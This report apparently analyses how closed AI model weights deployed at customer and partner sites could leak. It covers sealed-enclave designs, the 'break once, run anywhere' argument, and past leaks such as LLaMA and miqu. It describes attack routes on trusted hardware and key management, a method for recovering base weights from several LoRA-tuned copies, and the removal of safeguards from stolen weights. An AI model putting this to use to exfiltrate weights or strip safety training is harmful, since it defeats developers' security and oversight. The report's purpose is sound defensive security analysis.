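# Why one stolen copy is enough: protecting AI model weights deployed at many sites

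## Closed AI models on hardware the developer does not control

A closed AI model, such as Google's Gemini or the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, is one that people can use but cannot obtain a copy of. For years nearly all such models ran only in data centres belonging to the developer or a close cloud partner. Since 2025 some developers have also placed them on machines that customers, partner companies and government laboratories own or house, usually with technical measures to stop those hosts from reading or copying the model. This brings an old computer security problem to AI, because every host receives the same secret and one host's failure to protect it is enough to expose it.

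The secret is the model's weights. A large language model turns an input text into an output text through a long series of arithmetic operations, mostly matrix multiplications. The weights are the learned numbers in those multiplications. Training adjusts them little by little over an enormous body of text, and they contain everything the model has learned. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide from the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, puts the largest models at between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights. Anyone with the weights, compatible software and enough computing power can run the model.

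Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months, but the finished weights can be copied like any other file. At two bytes per weight, a common format, a trillion weights take up two terabytes. One of the 15-terabyte drives in the servers that Google specifies for its customers could hold seven copies. A stolen copy performs exactly as well as the original, and the owner may not notice the theft because the original is still there.

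Developers let people use a model in three main ways. Most often, the model runs on servers the developer controls, and customers send it questions over the internet through a programming interface (an API). The customers never handle the weights, and the developer can watch for misuse, change the model or cut a customer off. Some developers instead publish the weights for anyone to download, as Meta did with its Llama models, and permanently give up those powers. Sealed deployment falls between these two. The closed model runs on hardware the developer does not control, with its weights encrypted so that the machine's operator can use the model but cannot read the weights. The weights are still physically present there. In this report, a site is each separately run place that holds a usable copy of the weights, such as a bank's server room or a partner's data centre.

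Extraction means copying the weights out of a site in usable form. It differs from training an imitation on a model's answers, which a customer can attempt through an ordinary API and which produces a different model.

### How a sealed deployment works

Sealed deployment depends on trusted hardware, meaning chips that can run a program in a protected area of memory that even the machine's operating system cannot access. This area is called a trusted execution environment, or enclave. The hardware disables debugging tools inside the enclave and can issue an attestation, which is a signed statement of what the hardware is and what code it is running. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who controls everything on the machine outside the enclave. This assumption is right for a model on someone else's premises, where the host may be the attacker. The companies' reference design works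 roughly as follows.

1. The developer encrypts the finished weights and places the key in a key management system, a guarded service that releases keys only under set rules.
2. The encrypted file travels to the site. It is useless without the key, so it can sit on ordinary storage.
3. The host's machine starts an enclave containing a loader program. The loader carries no secrets of its own, and both parties can inspect its source code. The developer wants to be sure that it never writes the weights out, and the host that it never leaks users' data.
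4. The hardware computes digital fingerprints of the loader and of the system software beneath it. It signs them, together with a fresh public key for this enclave, and the enclave sends the signed document to the key management system.
5. The key management system checks the signature and the fingerprints. If they match the approved software, it encrypts the key to the weights with the enclave's public key and sends it back, so that only that enclave can open it.
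6. The enclave decrypts the weights in protected memory, loads the model and begins to answer questions.

Graphics processors (GPUs) complicate protection because they do most of the arithmetic but are separate from the main processor, so the weights have to travel between the two. Some GPUs, including NVIDIA's H100, have their own protected area and can receive the weights encrypted. Engineers can also attach a GPU without this feature to the main processor's enclave, but the weights then travel unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach is "not airtight".

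Usable weights exist on the developer's own systems before step 1, unless the developer trained the model inside an enclave. They also exist at every site from step 6 until the machine shuts down, because the chip needs the decrypted weights to run the model. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data that stays encrypted throughout, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge it too immature for the scale and speed that AI models need. For now, a sealed deployment always has readable weights somewhere inside the operator's machine. Its security depends on whether the protected memory can withstand someone with physical access to that machine, and researchers have repeatedly found flaws in trusted hardware.

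An attacker could also target the decryption key instead of the protected memory. In one scenario that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, an attacker takes over the developer's administrator account at a cloud provider, finds the encrypted weights in storage, changes the rules of the key management system and decrypts the file. Forging an attestation would also work, because the key management system would then release the key to an impostor. The guide's countermeasures include logging every decryption and keeping the key management system offline except when an enclave needs it. For the most dangerous models, the guide follows a report by the research institute RAND, which calls for a key that the enclave generates and never releases. Each measure leaves fewer ways to get the key, but the protected memory still holds the unencrypted weights.

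### Gemini on customers' and partners' servers

Google was early in selling such a product. In April 2025, Google's Shirodkar (2025) announced that Gemini would come to Google Distributed Cloud, a version of Google's cloud that runs on customers' own premises and scales from a single server to hundreds of racks. TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* called Gemini the first proprietary frontier model offered this way. Until then, companies that would not send their data to a cloud had to settle for open models. SC Media's list of early adopters included three Singaporean government bodies, the Japanese telecoms company KDDI and the technology company Liquid C2, so the weights were due to go to several countries from the start.

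The product comes in two forms. Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* describes the connected form, in which the customer buys and maintains the server while Google supplies and manages the software. Google Cloud specifies the hardware, including the network cards. The server is a Dell chassis with two Intel processors and eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs, and a Google technician must visit to set it up. Each deployment is one machine, so the whole model fits inside a single server. The model runs in confidential virtual machines, which are enclaves large enough to hold an entire virtual computer, and Intel's attestation service verifies them over a constant internet connection. If the "heartbeat" to Google stops for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it returns.

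Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* lists protecting model weights in use as a purpose of the design, alongside protecting customers' prompts. Dell, which makes the servers, says models and data stay encrypted from system memory to GPU memory, which would avoid the unencrypted transfer between the two.

The other form is air-gapped, with no connection to the internet or to Google. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes it as running on hardware that Google supplies. In April 2026, Cirrascale, a cloud company in San Diego, announced that it would also offer Gemini from its own data centres, either connected or fully air-gapped (Cirrascale, 2026). Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, told VentureBeat that the hardware belongs to Cirrascale or to the customer and is "completely outside of Google" (*Google’s Gemini can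 now run on a single air-gapped server*, 2026). A customer can keep the server in its own building. The smallest order is one server and customers never share one, so each new customer adds at least one more machine that holds the full weights. Driggers expected demand from major banks and from research institutions with laboratories around the world, and he also pitched the product for smaller countries where Google has no data centre.

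Driggers also described the safeguards. The model sits only in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. If somebody tampers with the protected environment, the machine shuts down and records the violation, and it must then go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. New versions of the model arrive over a brief private connection or, for customers who allow none, in a replacement server. VentureBeat concluded that even physical possession of the machine gives no access to the model. This is the purpose of the design, but the conclusion rests on a seller's description, and the article reports no attempt to break in. An air-gapped server also cannot send Google a heartbeat, so Google cannot use a missed heartbeat to detect trouble at the site.

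How much a thief would gain depends on which Gemini model is on the hardware. Driggers insisted that it was "full blown Gemini" with nothing missing. But on Google's own pages, the documentation for the connected form lists only Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Sambi refers to the latest Flash models. Flash is Google's lighter and cheaper line, so for the connected form, at least, the models that Google has named are not its strongest.

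### OpenAI's models at Los Alamos

The other well-documented case involves the U.S. government. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put o1 or another of its o-series reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) named Microsoft as a partner and the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia nuclear weapons laboratories as users.

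*What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), a Vox report that van der Weij excerpted on the forum LessWrong, describes how an OpenAI representative came to Los Alamos in May 2025 with armed security and the weights of o3 in locked metal briefcases. Those weights were the product of months of computation on a vast cluster. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that by late August o3 was running on Venado inside a classified network, for work that included the ageing of plutonium. The NNSA (2025), the federal agency responsible for the three laboratories, issued nearly the same text but specified only "o-series" models.

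The briefcases show that OpenAI took care to protect the weights in transit, but it is harder to establish what protects them now that they are on the machine. In its announcement, OpenAI promised a careful review of use cases and advice from its researchers with security clearances, both of which concern what the laboratories do with the model. Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory nor the NNSA mentioned encryption or attestation when announcing the project. Venado may therefore not be a sealed deployment in the strict sense. OpenAI may have relied on the fences, clearances and isolated network of a nuclear weapons laboratory, and accepted that some laboratory staff could in principle read the weights. Either way, Venado counts as a site in the argument about leaks, because it holds usable weights and OpenAI does not run the facility.

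OpenAI's terms for ordinary customers have moved in a similar direction, though less far. The 13 November 2026 version of its *Service terms* has a section on "Licensed Materials", which covers software, containers, data and other works that customers install on their own machines or private clouds. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to such documents, dates the section to 2 June 2026. Customers may not modify or redistribute the materials, and they must permanently delete every copy when the agreement ends. The wording is broad enough to include model weights but doesn't mention them. Customers may use the materials only with OpenAI's services or to connect to them, a restriction that fits software for connecting to those services better than a model that runs by itself.

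OpenAI's partnership with Dell also does not require OpenAI to ship weights to anyone. Under the plan that OpenAI (2026) announced in May, its coding agent Codex will connect to data that companies keep on Dell systems on their own premises, and the two firms will explore links for other "API-based solutions". A sealed product for businesses may come later, but the terms and the Dell announcement are not evidence of one.

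Other announcements do involve shipping weights. At Dell's conference in May 2026, NVIDIA said that Gemini 3.0 was available in preview on a newer Dell server, and that SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, would also bring its latest models to customers' premises. In both cases, NVIDIA's version of trusted hardware is meant to protect the model. The same announcement listed open-weight models for these Dell systems, including DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2.6. Open-weight models don't need this protection because anyone can already download them.

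### The argument in five premises

Each of these arrangements puts closed weights in a place that someone other than the developer runs, and the sellers hope for many more such places. The case for expecting a leak, meaning usable weights outside the developer's control, has five premises:

1. **The content is identical at every site.** Every server running a given model holds the same weights, so extraction at any one of them yields the whole model. This is the property that security engineers know as "break once, run anywhere".
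2. **A leaked copy cannot be recalled.** Once usable weights are in other hands, the developer cannot switch them off, and cannot find and delete every further copy.
3. **So every site must hold.** Given the first two premises, protection succeeds only if no site leaks for as long as the model matters. Success at all the others does not make up for one failure.
4. **More sites raise the odds.** Each additional site brings another operator, another building and another set of staff, and with them another chance of failure.
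5. **A more valuable model draws stronger attack.** The more a copy is worth, the more money, skill and patience thieves will spend on getting one.

The conclusion is that a valuable model deployed at many sites will probably leak.

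## One secret in many places: what "break once, run anywhere" means

The premise that every site holds the same content comes from the older problem of copied films and music. Engineers in that field called the danger "break once, run everywhere", or BORE. In September 2002, some of them argued on a public cryptography mailing list about whether new hardware could remove it. Their disagreement shows what the danger depends on.

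### The Palladium exchange

Palladium was Microsoft's plan to add a protected area, much like the enclaves in today's AI servers, to ordinary PCs. Programs running there could store data that no other program could read, and the private keys protecting that data stayed inside each machine's hardware. In a message headed *Re: dangers of TCPA/palladium*, Biddle (2002), who had worked on the project since 1997, admitted that hardware could always give Palladium false information. The design moved the problem from software to hardware without eliminating it.

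A month later, a list member asked why breaking Palladium would do less damage than breaking an operating system. Under the subject line *Cryptogram: Palladium Only for DRM*, Biddle (2002) answered that Palladium was "designed to fail well". He said that bugs should not expose secrets, and that exposed secrets should not lead to a BORE attack. (DRM, or digital rights management, restricts what buyers can do with films, music and software.) An anonymous correspondent signing as Nomen Nescio (2002) saw a contradiction, because anyone who broke one machine could take the decrypted content out of its vault, and that content "can indeed run everywhere".

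Biddle replied the next day. He called a machine "hacked" when someone has learned its root keys in a way its security model was meant to prevent. The hacker can then unlock everything that depends on those keys. If other machines protect the same data with the same key, the hacker can easily distribute the key. If every machine uses a different key, the stolen key is useless elsewhere, but the hacker can still decrypt the local copy. "Now rather than hand off the keys, you hand off the data," Biddle wrote. He still considered Palladium BORE-resistant for a unique secret under a unique key, because hacking one machine reveals nothing about the secrets on another. But he conceded that using it for global secrets, which are the same everywhere, reduces that resistance.

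David Wagner, a computer scientist at Berkeley, did not dispute how Palladium worked, but replied that nobody can judge BORE resistance without looking at the application (Wagner 2002). Suppose a record company stores a Britney Spears song in Palladium vaults. Anyone who extracts the song from one machine can spread it around the world, even if the keys on all the other machines are still safe. Wagner concluded that Palladium could not make DRM resistant to BORE attacks, and asked which applications it did help.

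Asokan (2002) had suggested an example to the list a few days earlier. A thief who steals a computer holding its owner's bank credentials can bypass the operating system by reading the storage directly. Tamper-resistant hardware could help, if it worked. Breaking into the computer would give the thief access only to that owner's account.

Wagner's reply leads to a definition with two conditions. An asset is open to "break once, run anywhere" if:

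1. what an attacker gets from any one of the places that hold it is enough to use the asset in full, and
2. the attacker can use it on equipment the owner does not control, without breaking into anywhere else.

The song meets both conditions, and so do a model's weights. Neither condition depends on how hard the first break is, so the asset still has the property even though excellent protection can make that break rare and expensive. Sealed deployments also face a harder opponent than Palladium did. A talk announcement, quoted in a message that Wash (2002) replied to, stated that Palladium was not designed to stop hardware attacks by whoever controlled the machine. A company that hosts a closed model on its own premises has that control.

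### The darknet argument

The same year, Biddle and three colleagues at Microsoft set out a fuller argument, speaking for themselves and not for the company. In *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, Biddle, England and colleagues (2002) used "darknet" for all the ways people share digital content, from file-sharing networks to copied DVDs and passwords sent by email. They made three assumptions:

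1. Some fraction of users will have any widely distributed object in a form they can copy.
2. Users will copy an object if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link users to one another.

Under the first assumption, some users, possibly experts, will defeat any protection, or the object will leak before anyone has protected it. Under the other two, copies will then spread, so someone who could never break the protection can get a copy from someone who got it from an expert. How well the protection holds against a typical customer therefore matters very little.

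Biddle and colleagues applied this reasoning to two extreme cases. Even sophisticated DRM would be useless if the darknet could deliver any object instantly to everyone who wanted it. If users lived in small groups that never exchanged anything with each other, even weak DRM would work well, because a break in one group would not help the others. Real networks fall between these extremes, and the researchers wanted measurements of how fast objects spread through them.

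This argument only partly applies to AI. Biddle and colleagues used "widely distributed" to mean sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous people, and they excluded military and industrial secrets. Among a million anonymous buyers, at least one is almost certainly able and willing to break the protection. Sealed deployments go to far fewer organisations, all known and under contract, so the first assumption needs separate support.

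The assumptions about spreading, however, matter less for weights. A record company loses little if one person has an unprotected song, because most of its loss comes from sharing. But one capable holder of a leading AI model, such as a rival company or a foreign government, could do much of the harm alone and might prefer not to share it. Biddle and colleagues noted that the size of films discouraged illegal downloading in 2002. The size of a leading model may also discourage casual sharing, but it would hardly hinder an organisation that had already extracted the weights. The darknet paper supports the claim that one break is enough, but it doesn't show how likely that break is.

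### Stolen keys, shared flaws and global secrets

A stolen device key, a shared flaw and a global secret are easy to confuse, and the similar terms BORE and BOBE add to the confusion. Biddle and colleagues also used BOBE, for "break once, break everywhere". They called a protection system BOBE-weak if a method that opens one device opens every other device of its type, and BOBE-strong if it does not. BORE is about whether the content, rather than the method, works elsewhere, so even in a BOBE-strong system, a song copied from a single opened device can still be played anywhere.

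Security writer Bruce Schneier calls exploiting a shared flaw a "class break." His example in *Class Break of TiVoToGo DRM* was a free program that stripped the protection from films recorded on TiVo boxes. Biddle and colleagues used the DVD as their model of a BOBE-weak system because code for defeating its encryption spread across websites and even appeared on T-shirts.

Satellite television shows that each problem can occur without the other two. Ross Anderson describes the cases in *Copyright and DRM*, a chapter of his textbook on security engineering. A satellite broadcasts the same scrambled signal to every subscriber. A smartcard in each receiver produces a stream of short-lived keys, called control words, that unscramble the picture.

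Suppose pirates copy one subscriber's device key into forged cards. The Eurocrypt system arranged its keys in a tree, so that each card held only the keys on its own branch. The operator could then send a new master key to every card except those using the stolen key, which took fewer than fifty messages even with ten million customers. The forged cards stopped working, and no other subscriber's key was exposed.

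The "blocker" exploited a shared flaw. Hobbyists wrote programs that stopped the operator's messages from reaching a card, including the message that switched it off, so a viewer could cancel a subscription and keep watching. The same programs could work on other cards, but each viewer had to use one on their own card, and doing so didn't extract a key.

Anderson describes how a global secret leaked when someone bought a second-hand PC and recovered deleted files from its disk. The files contained a television operator's complete subscriber management system, including its master keys. Enthusiasts used the files to write software that imitated a subscriber's card perfectly, except that it could ignore commands to switch off. Nobody had stolen a key from a customer's card or found a flaw in the cards. The control words were also a global secret, though a short-lived one, because every receiver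 tuned to a programme used the same ones. One paying viewer could record them and post them online so that people who had taped the scrambled broadcast could watch it.

Trusted hardware for AI has device keys too. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes processors with keys fused into the chip, which encrypt data on its way to memory. If each chip has its own key, stealing one opens only one machine. But that machine's memory contains the weights, which are the same everywhere. The three problems therefore have very different consequences in a sealed deployment:

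| What the attacker has | What it opens | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| A stolen device key | One machine | Stop trusting the key and replace the machine |
| A shared flaw | Every machine with the flaw, but the attacker must reach each one | Repair or replace the affected machines |
| The weights, a global secret | The whole model, with no further break | Protect the next model, since this copy is out of reach |

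A defence against one of these problems may do nothing about another. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) recommends a wide variety of chip designs, so that an adversary who defeats one design can attack only a fraction of all chips. This works well against a shared flaw. A government that relies on chips to enforce a rule, for example, keeps most of its control when one design in ten fails. But if every chip holds the same weights, a thief needs far fewer than a tenth of the chips. A shared flaw makes it easier to break into a site, but a thief does not need such a flaw to steal the weights, because a bribed technician or a mistake at a single site could be enough.

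### Four hard cases

In practice, a developer may not send every customer the same file in the same way. Four variations might seem to escape the definition.

Like the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, NVIDIA's design for closed models on customers' premises releases the key to the weights only after attestation. A developer could encrypt each customer's copy of the same weights with a different key. Someone who stole one bank's key could not use it to decrypt the copy sent to another bank, as they could if the banks shared a key.

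Each site must still decrypt its copy to run the model, and the decrypted weights are the same at every site. A thief can therefore hand off the data instead of the keys, as Biddle describes, and one break still suffices. Whether that break happens depends on the protected memory. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* states that the host's administrators cannot read the weights through normal control of the machine. It does not cover physical attacks or side channels, which are clues such as timing and power use that leak from a running chip.

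**Fine-tuning a model separately for each customer** would give each customer a different set of weights. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a task, and how much it changes the weights depends on the method. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights effectively unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

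Customers' fine-tuned versions of a model can hold the same secret even though supervised fine-tuning nearly always changes the weights. A thief wants a capable model, and each customer's version is a complete one. The versions also remain similar, because fine-tuning makes only small changes, even when it alters nearly every weight. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compared more than 110 pairs of open-weight models by measuring the overall magnitude of the weights in each layer, and found that models fine-tuned from the same base had very similar profiles.

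One break therefore suffices here too, unless fine-tuning has removed the abilities the thief wanted. Several breaks might even yield something that no customer received. A popular method called LoRA adds a simple correction to each of the model's matrices. If *W* is a matrix in the original model, customer *i* receives *W* + *M*ᵢ, where *M*ᵢ is "low-rank", meaning that a few patterns are enough to build it. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, showed how to work backwards from a few such versions:

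1. Average the customers' matrices to get a first guess at *W*.
2. Subtract the guess from each customer's matrix, and keep only the strongest patterns in what remains as an estimate of *M*ᵢ.
3. Subtract each estimate from its matrix, average the results to get a better guess at *W*, and repeat.

On a cluster of desktop graphics cards, the method recovered the original weights of Mistral-7B, a small open model, in under five minutes. It needs several fine-tuned versions of the model, and their corrections must have this simple form, so it does not work against every kind of fine-tuning. Where it does work, a thief who steals customised versions from several sites can recover the original weights they share.

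**An older or smaller version.** The developer keeps its best model in-house and sends customers a weaker one. One break exposes the weaker model but not the best one, whose weights are at none of the customers' sites. Chen and colleagues could perfectly distinguish pairs of different-sized models in the same series from pairs that share a base model. A small model's weights may reveal design choices that the developer reused in the large one, but they are not a compressed copy of it.

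The property therefore applies to each model separately. If customers of Google's connected product receive only the Flash models named in its documentation, a leak would expose Flash everywhere but leave Google's strongest model secret. How much this limits the damage depends on how useful the weaker model is to a thief, and for how long.

**A model may need the developer's service**, either only for permission to run or for something it uses to produce answers. The 2013 city-building game *SimCity* combined the two. Its maker, Maxis, had told the press that the game needed a connection because company servers did some of its computation. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Modder Runs SimCity Offline, Maxis Remains Silent* reported that an insider denied this and that a hobbyist then got the game running offline. Kato's *SimCity Modded For Offline Play* (2013) reported that the hobbyist used the game's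 debug mode to get past the timer that normally limited offline play, though saving a game still required the server.

Maxis later released an official offline mode, and its account in PC Gamer's *SimCity's upcoming offline mode the result of six and a half months of work* made the servers sound more important. The game had regularly fetched data about trade, workers and the surrounding region, and engineers had to write new code to produce it locally. Replacing that data took Maxis months, even though a hobbyist could get past the permission check.

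The heartbeat on Google's connected Gemini servers is a permission check that could limit an intruder's time on the machine. But someone who had already extracted the weights would load them into other software that doesn't require a heartbeat, so one break is still enough. Anderson describes the same weakness in early PC programs, whose copy-protection checks hobbyists removed. The remedy was to keep critical code where customers could not copy it, such as on a company's own server.

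For an AI model, this would mean holding back part of the computation. If the developer ran some of the model's layers on its own servers, a thief at a customer's site would get an incomplete model, and the first condition of the definition would fail. The protection would last only while the missing part was hard to rebuild and stayed off the site. Some other designs ship scrambled weights and keep the secret needed to use them in trusted hardware on the customer's machine. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes an attack that recovered the whole model because such a design reused its secret values. Keeping the missing part with the developer avoids this weakness, but the model then needs a connection for every answer, which an air-gapped customer cannot provide.

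## Why a leaked copy cannot be recalled, and what past leaks show

A developer that keeps part of a model on its own servers can disable every copy by switching that part off. A complete set of weights does not depend on anything the developer runs, so the developer cannot disable it this way. This is the basis of the second premise, that nobody can recall a leaked copy.

The three usual ways to take back or change something already handed over work only on copies the developer still controls.

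- **Revoking a key.** The developer can refuse to release the key the next time a machine starts. Weights that someone has already decrypted and copied need no key.
- **Ending a licence.** OpenAI's terms, for example, oblige customers to delete its licensed materials when the agreement ends. A thief never agreed to the terms, and a customer who secretly kept a copy has already broken them.
- **Sending an update.** Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, point out that the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to everyone, while the developer of a published model cannot make anyone install it. The holder of a leaked copy has even less reason to install a fix that restricts the model.

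A developer cannot cancel stolen model weights the way a bank cancels a stolen card. A cancelled card is worthless because shops check with the bank before accepting it, but a thief can run the weights on their own chips and get the same answers without the developer's approval.

### What the holder gains and loses

The thief's main gain is the model's abilities without the cost of creating them. RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who has the weights needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the plan of how its parts fit together. RAND estimated the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words, and a thief might work out the architecture from the structure of the weights. A thief with few questions to ask would pay more per answer,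 since a server costs money even when idle. But the thief would not need exotic equipment, since one server is enough to run Google's sealed Gemini.

The holder can also remove the safeguards. Some safeguards are separate programs that check questions and answers, and a thief can leave them out. Others come from training the model to refuse harmful requests, and further training can undo that. People often do this to open-weight models. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated", meaning that someone had removed their safeguards. The same techniques would work on stolen weights.

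Stealing a model's weights is worse than tricking a hosted model with a prompt. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) explains that a prompt may produce unsafe behaviour for a while, but it does not give the attacker a fully unconstrained copy. The developer can also notice the trick and block the account, but cannot see what anyone does with a stolen copy. The thief might also use the copy to attack the original. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may find flaws in closed models by studying similar open-weight ones. A stolen copy is identical to the model that the developer still offers, so a thief could test attacks on it in private and use only the ones that worked.

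Someone with a stolen copy gets no new versions or support from the developer and has to rebuild hosted tools such as web search. Selling access openly would invite a lawsuit, and most large companies would not buy from such a seller. These limits would matter a great deal to a business but much less to an intelligence service or a criminal group that wants the model for one purpose. The copy also loses value as better models become available, though the developer can do little to speed that up.

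### A secret copy and a public one

A thief may keep the weights secret or publish them. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on how the U.S. government could respond to AI threats, considers a scenario in which another state steals the weights of a very powerful model from an American developer. That state would have a good reason to keep them secret, since sharing them would give its rivals the same advantage.

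While only one group holds the copy, someone might still get it back or limit its use. Police could seize the drives, a court could order a company to delete the files, or a government could threaten retaliation if another state used the model or passed it on. But the victim first has to discover the theft, which is hard to notice because the original weights are still in place. If the thief is a foreign intelligence service, the police cannot search its data centre. Even if a government recovered a copy, the developer could almost never be sure that it was the only one, because a trillion-weight model fits on a single drive.

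Once someone posts the weights publicly, there is no single holder left to search or threaten. RAND notes that after a model becomes public there is "no longer value in securing specific copies of it". RAND was writing about deliberate release, but the same is true of a public leak. If a developer has placed a model at 100 sites and one of them leaks it onto the internet, the protection at the other 99 no longer keeps the model secret. If a thief instead takes the weights from one site and hides them, the other 99 are still worth guarding, because they can keep the next thief out.

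### Takedown notices, lawsuits and seizures

The NovelAI leak shows how much legal tools can do once a copy is public. NovelAI is a subscription service for writing stories and generating anime-style images. In early October 2022, an intruder broke into the company's private code repositories, and its image models were soon circulating on the anonymous message board 4chan. The company had not given customers the model weights; they used the models only through its website.

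NovelAI's parent company, Anlatan, used the DMCA, an American law that lets copyright owners ask websites to remove infringing material. A Hugging Face post titled *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い* reproduces a complaint that Anlatan sent to Google on 12 November about an online notebook that distributed the leaked files. Anlatan had to explain that Google's form would not accept the notebook's address. Hugging Face's *takedown-notices* includes a notice from NovelAI dated 22 November.

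On 30 November, nearly eight weeks after the break-in, Anlatan (2022) sent a takedown notice to the code-sharing site GitHub. The company had caught the same user distributing its model and code for the second time. The notice listed the user's repository and 23 copies made by other people, because GitHub requires owners to identify each copy separately. Anlatan entered "N/a" for the infringer's contact details. The repository contained some of NovelAI's code and links for downloading the leaked software. Deleting it would remove the links but not the files they led to.

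A takedown notice also has legal limits. GitHub's *Guide to submitting a DMCA takedown notice* says that the process covers only copyrighted material, and whether copyright protects model weights is unsettled because an automated process computes them. If the user who posted the material files a counter notice, GitHub restores it within 10 to 14 days unless the owner tells GitHub that they have gone to court. A lawsuit can stop a known company from building a product on leaked weights, but it does little against anonymous people in many countries.

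Bengio and colleagues consider removing a model from the main hosting sites a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. More determined people can find the model elsewhere or get it from someone who saved it. A fast takedown may therefore leave far fewer people with the weights, but some will still have them.

Seizing computers may also fail to remove a file shared through BitTorrent. BitTorrent splits a file into pieces that downloaders can pass on to one another, so no central computer has to hold it. Even if police seized many of the computers, the file would remain available as long as the others had all the pieces between them. Some people now use BitTorrent to preserve AI models. In *Turn AI into torrents that live forever*, Pirate Face promises links to open models "that can never be taken down". A Korean forum post, *LibreAGI* (2026), describes a members-only site whose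 users earn four times the normal credit for sharing a model when only one copy is left.

Such promises of permanence go too far, because a deleted model does disappear if nobody has kept a copy. LibreAGI exists to prevent that. On 30 November 2026 its public catalogue held 33 entries totalling about 936 gigabytes, less than half the size of a single trillion-weight model. All of the original repositories were still on Hugging Face the next day, so LibreAGI had not yet had to rescue a model from deletion. Volunteers might not keep a much larger leaked model available for years. But the second premise requires only that the developer cannot force everyone to delete the model, not that a copy lasts forever, and none of these tools can force everyone to delete it.

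Around the end of 2024, NovelAI published the weights of its "oldest anime model" for research and personal use. This was very probably one of the models that had leaked. The release page directs readers to the newer models on NovelAI's website. The company never got the old model back and recovered by building better ones.

### Leaks through trusted recipients

In the other known cases, the developer had already given the weights to outsiders. An early example is Stable Diffusion, an image generator from Stability AI. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, it reportedly leaked on 4chan before its release date in August 2022, and users there made pornographic fakes of celebrities with it. Stability AI had been sharing the model with researchers and published the weights itself later that month. The company lost some control over the timing, but it had never planned to keep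 the weights secret.

Meta lost control more seriously with LLaMA, a family of language models, the largest with 65 billion weights. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that LLaMA beat OpenAI's older GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in a comparison. On 24 February 2023, Meta offered the weights to researchers in universities, governments and other organisations who applied and accepted a licence that ruled out commercial use. A week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package on 4chan. Futurism's *Loose Lips* concluded that the source was most likely a person with early access. Meta did not deny the leak and filed takedown requests, but users had already put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face. That July, Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download and allowed most companies to use it commercially.

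The case most like a deployment at customers' sites came in January 2024. An anonymous user posted a language model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, and users noticed that it resembled the models of Mistral, a French AI company. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an old Mistral model. The file had been compressed by rounding the weights, so it would have performed slightly worse than the original. It also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer trace a copy. Mensch left a comment suggesting that the poster might consider crediting Mistral, but did not ask for the file's removal.

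Mistral could be relaxed about the leak because it had better models by then. But the leak required no hacking, since a customer had the weights as an ordinary file and one of its employees uploaded them.

### How RAND and the Safety Report can both be right

RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one leading model, and arguably a second, had already leaked and could not be recovered, citing news reports on LLaMA and the Mistral model. Bengio and colleagues wrote that, as of December 2025, there were no confirmed and publicly documented cases of model weight theft.

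RAND's statement covers any irreversible leak, however it happened, while Bengio and colleagues' statement covers only theft, although they introduce the subject by saying that closed weights can get out through "theft or leakage". Meta and Mistral had given the weights to people who were allowed to have them, and one of those people seems to have passed them on. Whether weights were stolen or leaked matters little to the developer afterwards, because either way they are out of its control.

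An intruder took NovelAI's weights and the company said so publicly, which looks very much like a confirmed theft. The Safety Report's statement is therefore too broad if it covers every closed model. It is more defensible for the leading models discussed in the same passage, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. NovelAI's model was a specialised image generator built on Stable Diffusion, whose weights were already public. RAND's footnote also omits NovelAI, presumably because its model was not among the most capable of its time.

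There appears to be no confirmed leak of a leading closed model's weights from 2025 or 2026, but there are unconfirmed claims. In *numbat*, for example, the anonymous Hugging Face user burner22 describes an upload as part of an unfinished Anthropic model with about 14 trillion weights. The user advertises the exact match between the files and the accompanying code, but anyone inventing the files could have written code to match them. The file list also names only the first of 772 pieces, so the listed files would not be a usable model even if they were genuine.

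A better-supported warning from 2026 concerns imitating models without copying their weights. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reported that the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA had accused China-based AI companies of training their models on the answers of American models. This may be weak evidence that those companies did not have the weights, since a company that had them would have less need to collect answers. But a government could have stolen the weights without giving them to its country's companies.

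### What the record shows about the number of holders

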